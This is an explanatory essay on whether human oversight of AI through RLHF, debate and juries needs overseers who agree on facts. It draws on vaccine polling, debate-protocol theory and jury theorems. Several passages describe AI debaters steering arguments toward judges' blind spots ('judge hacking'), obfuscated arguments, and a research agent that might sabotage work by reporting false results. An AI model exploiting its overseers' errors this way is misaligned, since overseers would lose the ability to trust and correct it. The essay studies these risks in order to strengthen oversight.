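# Does human oversight of AI depend on overseers agreeing about facts?

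## What a shared factual baseline is, and where oversight might need one

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of people's judgments to train, test and correct AI systems. People rate a model's answers, decide which of two models has argued better, and tell developers how a model ought to behave. Developers usually combine many such judgments into one verdict. This causes few problems when the people judging differ only in how carefully they read, but if they hold different beliefs about the world, it is less clear how reliable the verdict is, or how much they would have to agree on for it to be reliable at all.

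Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether to spread a toddler's vaccines over more visits, and the chatbot drafts two replies. One explains that no good evidence supports spacing out the shots. The other recommends spacing them out as healthier. Two annotators, whom the developer pays to compare answers, read both drafts carefully and choose differently because they believe different things about vaccines. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found in October that about half of parents mistakenly believe spacing out vaccines is healthier for children. If the developer picked two parents at random, they would disagree about this about half the time.

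Other vaccine questions divide people by party. In January 2026, KFF found that 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident in the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, compared with 82% and 52% for flu vaccines. A developer could therefore get a different verdict on the same two drafts by recruiting annotators in a different place. Much of the disagreement is tentative, though. When KFF asked 2,480 US adults in May 2026 about four false vaccine claims, fewer than one in ten called any given claim definitely true, and at least half answered "probably true" or "probably false". New evidence might still change the mind of an annotator who is unsure.

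### Where human judgment enters

The annotators in the example are taking part in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. First, annotators rank a model's outputs. Second, where several people have ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule. Third, the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that scores any new output. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to train the chatbot to produce outputs that rate highly. Combining the rankings can hide disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this step assumes aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

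Rating works less well when a model's output is too long or technical for the rater to check. Researchers call the problem of rewarding good behaviour in that situation scalable oversight. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes one proposed method, called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, about where to go on holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed these considerations unaided but can follow them. The hope is that honest arguments beat dishonest ones when both sides argue as well as they can.

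Developers also ask the public for general rules. In constitutional AI, a language model ranks outputs by applying written principles, which the designers normally choose. Coyne describes a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body chooses the principles, and its authority to do so depends on features such as how well it represents the public.

People remain involved even when a machine does the ranking. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) counts constitutional AI among the methods in which oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement". In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find such judgments at every stage of training, from curating data to auditing finished systems.

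### Three things overseers might have in common

The phrase "shared factual baseline" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about whether oversight needs one often seem to mean different ones. Overseers might share the answer itself, as when two annotators both believe that spacing out vaccines does no good. They might share the background evidence, accepting the same studies as genuine but drawing different conclusions from them. Or they might share a procedure for settling disputes, in which they would consult the same sources, follow the same steps, and accept the result.

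People can agree on a fact without agreeing on where to check it. For example, two people can agree that a vaccine is safe when one trusts a federal agency and the other trusts only the family doctor. People who disagree about the vaccine today can also agree by the evening if they are willing to look it up in the same place.

In the vaccine case, even a common procedure, which can sound like the least demanding of the three, has become hard to find. *One Year In* (2026), from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports a poll of 2,205 US adults on whether they trust health recommendations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. CDC also changed its position on vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025 it replaced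 its web page on the subject, according to FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. The new page, *Autism and Vaccines*, describes the statement that vaccines do not cause autism as "not an evidence-based claim". Rigorous studies have repeatedly found no link, and the World Health Organization's expert committee reviewed the evidence and reaffirmed that there is none, as NDTV reported in *No Autism Risk From Vaccines*. Annotators told to "follow the official health authority" would therefore have reached different answers depending on the month and on which authority they thought was meant.

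### Facts, values and a single click

The two annotators might instead disagree about values, meaning what is good or what a system ought to do. The one who preferred the second draft may know that spacing out vaccines has no benefit but think a chatbot should respect a nervous parent's wishes. No study of vaccine schedules would resolve that disagreement. The developer sees the same click in either case, so can't tell from it whether the annotators disagree about facts or values.

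Irving and Askell argue that judgments of fact and value are mixed in the training data. When people rate statements as better or worse, the better ones might include "rain falls from clouds", "rain is good for plants" and "many people dislike rain". The first is a plain fact. The second is also factual but depends on an idea of what is good for a plant, and the third is a fact about what people value. A model trained on such ratings learns all of this together. Applying values also depends on getting facts right. A rule that refers to gender, for example, works only if the system can recognise gender. Irving and Askell cite commercial classifiers that misclassified the gender of 1% of white men and up to 34% of Black women, so two overseers could endorse the same rule and the system could still treat people unequally when applying it.

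Disagreement also has other sources. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and differences of interpretation alongside plural values. Experts also disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement among experts who rated the safety of mental-health chatbots to their professional frameworks, and describes it as normative. Disagreements among annotators are therefore not always about facts, but dismissing them all as differences in values would also be a mistake, because the parent in the example needs a correct answer about vaccines.

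### What an annotator's judgment is for

Whether a factual disagreement matters depends partly on why the developer asked people for their judgment. Coyne distinguishes three roles that an annotator's judgment can play: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators try to answer as the designers would. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Factual disagreement is a problem here, but it is easy to fix because the designers can overrule any annotator. The drawback is that the whole pool inherits the designers' mistakes. If the designers had believed in spacing out vaccines, for example, the screening would have removed the annotators who knew that this was wrong.

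When annotators serve as evidence, they tell the designers something they don't already know. Coyne divides this role by what the evidence is about. If the question is what a community finds offensive, disagreement is part of the finding, and the developer should record its extent instead of settling it by majority vote. Whether a medication dosage is correct has one right answer, so annotators who judge it reliably should tend to converge, and if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

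How much damage wrong judgments do then depends on the kind of error. Random errors, such as misreading a decimal point or clicking the wrong button, vary from one judgment to the next, so their effect shrinks when a developer averages many judgments. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of question, and averaging doesn't remove them. If half of all parents hold the same mistaken belief about spacing out vaccines, polling ten thousand of them instead of a hundred gives a more precise estimate of how common the belief is, but no better evidence about vaccines. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human ratings.

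Under authority, annotators decide how the system should behave because of whom they represent. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose members must be randomly chosen or representative but need not be unanimous, so how often they agree is the wrong test of their work. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the public deserves a binding say on whether a chatbot should state it.

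Factual disagreement can still matter when the overseers' role is to exercise authority, because their choice may rest on a factual premise. A representative panel may have every right to decide how cautious a model should be about vaccines, but if most of its members believe that the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine causes autism, their decision will address a problem that does not exist. Coyne allows for roles that combine authority with evidence, and borrows the philosopher David Estlund's analogy of a jury, whose verdict people have reason to accept both because juries tend to reach the truth and because jurors are drawn at random from the population.

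### Three answers to the question

**Overseers must agree on the facts.** When overseers contradict each other on a factual question, at least one of them is giving the system a wrong answer. The developer often cannot tell which, because it turned to human judges for lack of an answer key. Agreement is then the best available sign that the judges are responding to something beyond their own opinions, and Coyne expects agreement on factual questions for the same reason. Methods for scalable oversight also seem to depend on it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, point out that current methods break a hard problem into small ones and assume that a single person can judge each small one clearly and correctly. If that assumption held, any two competent judges would give the same verdict, so a split between them shows that it has failed.

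Barack Obama made the political version of this argument in a January 2017 speech, saying that without "some common baseline of facts", opponents talk past each other and compromise becomes impossible (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2017). In the same sentence he asked for a willingness to admit new information, which is closer to a shared procedure. The most defensible form of this view does not require people to agree about everything. Irving and Askell suggest that a system which detects that a question depends on human disagreement can choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or return the question to people for more deliberation. A developer could train a model only on what overseers agree about and have it hold back elsewhere.

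Even on this view, agreement does not prove a claim true. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, and were wrong. They think breaking a problem up helps even if experts disagree, as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. It is an open question whether this holds for the research tasks they care about.

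**Overseers need only shared evidence and a shared procedure.** On this view, judges can start out with different answers, because the purpose of argument is to change minds. Irving and Askell come closest to holding this view. They want debate experiments in which the judge does not know the answer beforehand but must be able to check some facts, either by recognising them as true or by looking them up. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge has not, arguing will not help the judge work out how it landed.

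Irving and Askell give the example of a game in which two players can see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge cannot. One player lies about the animal. Both can say anything and draw rectangles on the hidden image, but at the end each reveals a single pixel, whose color cannot be faked. The honest player keeps narrowing the dispute to a smaller patch of the picture until one pixel is enough to expose the lie. In informal play, the honest player usually won. Irving and Askell consider a single judge, but the idea extends fairly naturally to several. Judges who began with opposite guesses could reach the same verdict, provided they all accept that the revealed pixel is accurate.

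The vaccine dispute would need something to serve the same purpose as the pixel, perhaps a table of trial results that both annotators accept as genuine. Harvard and the de Beaumont Foundation ask for roughly this in public health when they call for agreement on the underlying evidence even while the parties debate policy. The CDC episode shows how people can come to dispute the sources themselves. The view also needs judges who will change their minds when the evidence changes. Irving and Askell warn that a judge with strong confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for existing beliefs, might reward misleading arguments, so that debate would amplify the bias instead of correcting it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, treat such biases as a source of systematic error in scalable oversight generally.

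**Overseers don't need to agree, provided they are right often enough and do not err together.** If each member of a panel is right more often than wrong, and their mistakes fall on different questions, the majority will be more reliable than the individual members. Irving and Askell cite this result, Condorcet's jury theorem, and note that voting makes things worse if the members are wrong more often than right. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2022. According to Coyne, its researchers did not filter annotators by agreement, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Disagreement can even be reassuring here, because it shows that the overseers are not all making the same mistake.

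The words "do not err together" matter most here. People who read the same news or belong to the same party tend to be wrong about the same things, and statisticians call such errors correlated. Training may select for these errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when a developer optimises a system for human approval, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A panel that is right about most everyday questions could then repeatedly face questions on which it is wrong.

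*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a form of debate that tolerates mistaken human answers to a small fraction of the questions asked, even if nobody knows which answers are wrong. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked how anyone could verify that fraction by experiment when many of the questions have no answer key. The reply was that, for some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time can supply better answers for comparison. For the vaccine question, that would mean a panel of specialists, and the developer would still have to decide whose specialists to ask.

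## What the theory of AI debate assumes about its human judge

The idea of tolerating a small fraction of mistaken answers comes from several years of theoretical work on debate. That work is useful here because anyone writing a proof has to state their assumptions, including those about the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original game, in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, take turns making short statements before the judge picks a winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

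### How debate shrinks a question

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000, and the judge has time to check only one number. The right answer is 168, but Alice says 169. Bob objects, so Alice has to say how many of her primes are in the lower half of the range. She says 95, which is true, but this commits her to 74 primes in the upper half, where there are only 73. Bob disputes the upper half, Alice has to divide that in two as well, and they continue until, after about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number. By then Alice might have to claim that 871 is prime, and the judge can check that it is 13 times 67. A range of a billion numbers would take only about thirty rounds.

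The judge in this example never sees most of the count. The judge can rely on one line of argument because Bob could have chosen any other part of the range if the error had been there. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no error to point to and would have lost.

All of this depends on the premise, stated by Irving and colleagues, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim, which may hold in some settings and fail in others. One way it can fail involves the debaters. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes arguments that break a problem into parts so that both debaters know at least one part is wrong but neither can tell which. Bob then knows that Alice is lying but can't show where.

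The premise can also fail because of the judge. Few people will insist that 871 is prime once they have seen that 13 × 67 = 871. But a debate about vaccines might end with the question of whether a particular trial was well conducted, which a judge could get wrong.

The main theorem in the 2018 paper avoids this problem by replacing the human with an algorithm that labels each statement true or false. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate before such a judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This class is thought to be far larger than the class the judge could solve alone. But an algorithm always gives the same verdict on the same statement, so the theorem does not cover two judges who disagree.

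Irving and colleagues separately raise a worry about real judges, who tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's reply may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues argue that debate works once judges are good enough, but they leave open whether people are. They suggest remedies such as taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, giving extra weight to people who judge well, and finding out which questions people can't judge with confidence.

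### People as an oracle

A later paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), includes human judgment in the mathematics by modelling it as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. Its example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan in ordinary language to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and then run the statistics. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgment, so each of those decisions requires a query to the oracle.

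Asking people about every study would take too much work. In the simplest version of the debate, Alice therefore carries out the whole plan herself, predicts what people would say at each step, and writes everything down. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. A person judges only that step, and the verdict decides the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that longer work need not require asking people more questions.

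People don't always give the same answer, so the paper also covers an oracle whose answers vary. Alice must then predict how often people would say yes. In the example, she says there is a three in four chance that a person would call a certain study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters. The protocol still works when raters disagree, because Alice wins by correctly predicting how they split, whether or not the study is flawed.

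*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* requires the protocol to create the same training incentives as unlimited human judgment would. The theorem thus shows that a debate can reach, with little human judgment, the conclusion that an enormous amount of it would have reached, but not that this conclusion is true.

The theorem for varying answers also requires that if the chance of a "yes" shifts by at most δ on every question, the chance that the whole procedure ends in "yes" shifts by less than Kδ, where K is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need this condition because tiny errors could otherwise add up over a long computation, but it also limits how much the result depends on whom the developer recruits. If K is 2 and two pools of judges never differ by more than 5 percentage points on any question, switching pools changes the chance of a final "yes" by less than 10 points.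 KFF's poll on the safety of COVID-19 vaccines found Democrats and Republicans 51 points apart. For pools that far apart, the limit is 102 points, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't change by more than 100 points.

A fixed number of questions can still be very large. Even when K is 1, the published protocol's sample size is about twenty million answers for the one disputed step, although this is a worst-case figure from a proof.

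Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* puts the model in compact form. The human oracle is a function

H : X → ΔY

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. Given a question, H returns the chance of each answer. A procedure called M decides which questions to ask and what to do with the replies. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe M as something nobody could afford to run. It would work through every argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges rule at the end of every line. Debate is a shortcut to the same result. The assumption about people is then that M(H), the procedure run with real human answers, is safe.

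### What disagreement does to the oracle

M can reduce random error by asking the same question many times. If each rater gets a question right 60% of the time because of careless slips, the majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time. But if 60% of the pool sincerely believe the false answer, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a single rater. If the pool is evenly divided, the majority is equally likely to be right or wrong, however many people are asked.

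Disagreement on a yes-or-no question of fact also sets a minimum for error. If 30% of a pool give one answer and 70% give the other, at least 30% are wrong, and 70% are wrong if the majority is mistaken. The theory requires the verdict that M extracts from overseers to be correct, whether or not they agree with each other. For that purpose, a pool that splits 70–30 in favour of the truth is better than one that is unanimous and mistaken.

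Writing the judge as a single function H also assumes that the developer recruits raters the same way each time. If the developer always draws them at random from one pool, H is a single function, however much the people in that pool disagree. If the developer recruits in Massachusetts one month and Texas the next, the verdict may depend on who was available, and there are two functions, H₁ and H₂. A proof that M(H₁) is safe doesn't show that M(H₂) is safe.

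Mixing raters with different standards in a single run can also cause problems. Suppose half the raters in the caffeine review consider industry funding a clear flaw and half do not. If only one rater reads each study, whether a study is included depends on who read it, and the final collection follows neither group's standard. The raters could fix this by agreeing on a shared procedure for deciding what counts as a flaw, even if they still disagreed about caffeine.

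### Allowing for a few wrong answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left it as an open problem whether debate could cope with an oracle that is simply wrong about some questions. Irving's 2025 post offers a partial solution, which starts from a weaker assumption about people:

Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Here μ is a distribution over questions and ε is a small number such as 0.01. In words, people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions. Since H returns a range of answers, the natural interpretation of "wrong" is that the answer most people would give is wrong.

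The protocol then lets Bob, who is trying to show that Alice's claim is false, pick a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of all questions, as weighted by μ. Whenever the debate reaches a question in the set, Bob may replace the human answer with any other.

Suppose Alice argues that spacing out vaccines is healthier, and her case rests on points that most of the judges get wrong. Bob can put those points in the set, supply the right answers, and win. But when Alice is right, Bob can also replace correct answers with false ones, so she needs an argument that still stands after losing any ε of the answers. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if such an argument exists. The outcome with realistic debaters is less clear.

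A comment on the post objects that the answers bearing on any one question may be such a small fraction of all answers that Bob can overrule every one of them. Questions about vaccine schedules, for example, surely make up less than 1% of what people ask. If ε is 0.01, Bob could reverse all the human answers to them, and Alice could not prove anything about vaccine schedules unless some other kind of evidence was enough.

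Bob's set is also far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Anyone can then check whether a question is in the set by asking Cliff, which is reset to its saved state after each reply so that its answers can't shift to suit the argument. Testing Cliff on questions drawn from μ would show whether it rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not yet have a way around that.

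### Which questions the fraction counts

The choice of μ, so far described only as "a distribution over questions", matters a great deal. μ could be a natural distribution of the questions people ordinarily face, or the induced distribution of questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. The two can be very different because debaters choose where to take an argument.

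Suppose people err on 1% of ordinary questions, but 40% of the questions reached at the ends of debates are the kind they get wrong. They would then get 40% of those questions wrong, even though their judgment was no worse, because debates would reach the difficult questions forty times as often as ordinary life does.

Bob's power to overrule answers doesn't fully solve this, whichever distribution the developer uses. If the 1% limit applies to the questions reached in debate, Bob can correct only one in forty of the wrong answers. Raising the limit to 40% would let him correct them all, but it would also let him reverse 40% of the answers in a debate where Alice is right, and few arguments could succeed under those conditions. If the 1% limit applies to ordinary questions, it just covers everything that people get wrong. But Bob could use the same 1% to overrule correct answers to other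 questions that come up often in debate.

A developer can always sample the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and collecting the questions they arrive at, but the natural distribution may be unknown. In either case, the claim that people are wrong on at most ε of the questions remains an assumption.

Wei Dai's objection about measuring ε applies here. Irving's suggestion of comparing people's answers with those of a more expert team works only if the developer also knows μ, which Irving admits is hard to know. A second reply is that the developer could skip measuring ε and keep raising it, which gives Bob more power, until the system stopped making progress on a task such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving does not think much of this option but expects developers to need it for a number of safety settings. It provides as much protection as the task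 allows, but it does not show whether the human error rate is below the chosen limit. On a subject where the pool is badly mistaken, the rate could easily be above it.

### What the debate safety case asks of people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their sketch relies on using debate to train the agent to be honest. One of its key assumptions, "good human input", is that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions people will actually have to judge, which seems to mean the induced distribution.

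In this scheme, H can be one person's judgment, or the average or a sample of several people's judgments. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they require only a limit on systematic error. This limit applies to how far people's judgments differ from reality and, because people can't judge every debate, to how far the model that imitates them differs from their judgments.

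Buhl and colleagues propose testing the first part with trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, although success there might not extend to subjects without known answers. In those subjects, they could check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases, but this would miss any bias that nobody has identified. Nobody knows how low the error has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They suggest giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and perhaps letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong.

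Buhl and colleagues also make the problem easier by narrowing the subject. Their case covers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes questions that involve value judgments, partly because they expect less systematic bias on the questions it covers. A dispute about vaccines would be out of scope. They acknowledge that researchers still bring cognitive biases and faulty reasoning to their own field.

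Disagreement among judges may matter less to this safety case than a false belief that most of them share. The safety case relies on a debate protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), in which Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. The protocol works only where small changes in those probabilities would not change the final result, and otherwise it returns no answer. If a result depends on a point where the judges divide 50–50, a slight change in the pool could reverse it, so the protocol would probably return no answer, which is unhelpful but safe. If 70% of the judges hold the same false belief, a slight change in the pool would not affect the result, and the protocol could return the wrong answer.

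Newer theory has improved the debaters' side of the game more than the judge's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which Bob only has to understand which of Alice's smaller claims matter most to the outcome, whereas before he had to work out which one was false. The paper also proves that no protocol of this kind can do better, but the proof still treats human judgment as a black box that can only be asked questions.

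### Replacing the judge with a jury

In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, argues that debaters can exploit a judge who makes systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Training would then produce the 40% in the example above, since a debater who learned where people go wrong would win more often by steering the argument there. Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this "judge hacking" in the title of a June 2026 paper. Debaters may not need to change the subject, since Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative presentation alone shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

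As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate and their combined verdict replaces a single person's answer. In the notation above, the jury is a new H, and under the theory it too must be right about nearly all of the questions that debaters bring to it. Voudouris expects juries to help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but warns that combining their votes can amplify a bias they share. A debater would gain little from a misconception that only one juror holds, and would do better to look for a mistake that most of the jurors make.

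## What voting theory says about panels that disagree or err together

The case for letting overseers disagree rests on the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It covers yes-or-no questions with a correct answer. It assumes that every juror has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that jurors vote independently, so one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a larger jury (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

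Suppose three jurors are each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in another 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such jurors, it would be right 92% of the time. If each juror were right only 30% of the time, a majority of three would be right in 21.6% of cases.

The theorem doesn't require the jurors to agree. The three jurors in the example are unanimous only 37% of the time, including the 2.7% when all three are wrong, yet the panel is right more often than any one of them.

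Jurors don't have to be equally accurate either. In a large jury of independent voters, the majority is likely to be right as long as the jurors' average accuracy stays above one half. In a small jury, the way accuracy is spread also matters. *More, better or different?* (2024) recounts Wassily Hoeffding's result that among three-person juries with an average accuracy of 70%, the best has two members who are always right and one who is right 10% of the time. The two accurate members always outvote the third when the third is wrong, so the majority is always right.

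Independence is harder to obtain. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that their votes can still have common causes, such as a misleading witness they all heard or a method of reasoning they all learned. The theorem also assumes people vote for what they believe, but under some rules, such as unanimity, a juror who wants the right outcome can have a reason to vote differently.

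### When jurors make the same mistakes

One way to model shared mistakes is to give each question its own value q, the chance that a juror drawn from the pool will get it right. An easy question might have a q of 0.95, and one with misleading evidence a q of 0.2. Even if jurors vote independently once they have the question, their errors will cluster on the misleading ones. The beta-binomial model assumes that q varies across questions according to a beta distribution with parameters

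α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the jurors' average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between two jurors' errors. As ρ approaches 0, q becomes the same for every question, which is Condorcet's case. As ρ approaches 1, the jurors are either all correct or all wrong.

For a given q, a majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, so the panel's overall accuracy is the average of that expression over all questions. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, the average of q² is 0.595 and the average of q³ is 0.5355, which gives 71.4%. Moderate correlation reduces the benefit of adding two jurors from 8.4 percentage points to 1.4. With ρ = 1, the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as one juror.

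*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) shows that a panel's accuracy need not approach 100% as it adds members if the share of correct votes follows a beta distribution. In the paper's example with ρ = 0.5, even an infinitely large panel would be right only about 73% of the time.

Developers increasingly use panels of AI judges in place of human raters, and researchers can measure ρ well in these panels because they can ask them thousands of questions. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by asking one model the same question several times. On LLMBar, a set of difficult comparisons between two answers, error correlations were 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. The formula for independent votes missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, and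 the beta-binomial formula missed it by 0.8.

A model repeats its own mistakes, and different models also share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five openly available models. Among three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), it was 0.56. Each of the three was right at least 91% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

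Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Unanimity was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared to be.

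Kohli estimates that human panels do better, with ten annotators worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. But the answer key is the majority view of 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most of them make counts as correct. The estimate therefore can't reveal the shared false beliefs that would cause the most trouble for human oversight.

Adding judges who make different mistakes can help if they are accurate enough. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strong models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own, even though they shared many errors.

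An average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in one subgroup of judges, the measured correlation for the whole panel can fall while its majority decisions get worse. A politically divided panel of people might show the same pattern, since its members would share errors with their own group but not with the other.

### A panel split into two groups

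In a polarised pool, an evaluator's judgment has three parts:

judgment = truth + group offset + noise

The group offset is the gap between the truth and the group's average judgment, and the noise is the difference between one person's judgment and that average. In a large panel the noise averages out, leaving only the offsets, each weighted by its group's share of the panel. On a yes-or-no question, the equivalent of an offset is a group accuracy well below 100%.

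Suppose that on one question, members of group A are right 90% of the time and members of group B are right 5% of the time. If a developer recruits 60% of a large panel from A and 40% from B, the share of correct votes is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%

and the majority is right. If the developer recruits equally from both groups, the share is 47.5% and the majority is wrong. The switch comes when A's share is about 53%. Nobody in either group has changed their mind, and nobody has voted carelessly.

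A bigger panel would be right less often. If the developer draws people at random from an evenly split pool, the majority is right about 31% of the time with 101 people and about 6% with 1,001.

The 60–40 panel reaches the right answer even though its two groups disagree almost completely, so agreement is not required. A large panel needs its members' average accuracy to be above one half on each question, which means the panel's composition can decide the verdict.

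The words "on each question" matter because jurors can do well on average and still be mostly wrong on some questions. Suppose jurors are right 90% of the time on seven questions out of ten and 20% of the time on the other three. Their overall accuracy is 69%, but a large panel will almost certainly get the seven right and the three wrong, and adding jurors won't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann. As a panel grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the circumstances, such as the evidence everyone has seen, favour the right answer, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

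A developer can't solve the problem by finding one good mix of people, because the group that is usually right on one question may be usually wrong on another. Suppose B is right 90% of the time on a second question and A is right 5% of the time. Only 39% of the 60–40 panel's votes are then correct, so the majority is wrong. The majority is right on the first question only if A's share of the panel is above 53%, and on the second only if it is below 47%, so no single mix gets both right.

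When a panel is split evenly between the two groups, the majority is right whenever the groups' accuracies add up to more than 100%. If the mistaken group in each case were right 15% of the time instead of 5%, the panel would answer both questions correctly, with 52.5% of the vote. A small dissenting minority within the mistaken group can therefore decide the outcome.

Giving more weight to better judges could also help. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that the theorem's conditions are very unlikely to hold for an arbitrary set of independent voters, but almost certain to hold once the votes have weights that track competence well enough. In the two-question example, though, the weights would have to favour A on one question and B on the other, so the developer would need to know which group to trust on each subject. The groups would probably disagree about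 that.

### What diversity does for an average

People who recommend varied panels often rely on an identity about numerical estimates, sometimes known as the diversity prediction theorem:

(crowd's error)² = average individual squared error − diversity

The crowd's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, and diversity is their variance, the average squared distance between each member's estimate and the crowd's. The identity is simple algebra. If θ is the truth, x is one person's estimate and m is the crowd's average, then x − θ = (x − m) + (m − θ). Squaring both sides and averaging over the crowd makes the cross term vanish, because the distances x − m add up to zero. This leaves

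average of (x − θ)² = average of (x − m)² + (m − θ)²

Suppose wind provides 20% of a country's electricity. Everyone in group A guesses 22% and everyone in group B guesses 12%. A crowd split evenly between the two groups guesses 17% on average, so its squared error is 3² = 9. The average individual squared error is (4 + 64)/2 = 34. Both guesses are 5 points from the crowd's average, so diversity is 5² = 25. This matches the identity, since 34 − 25 = 9.

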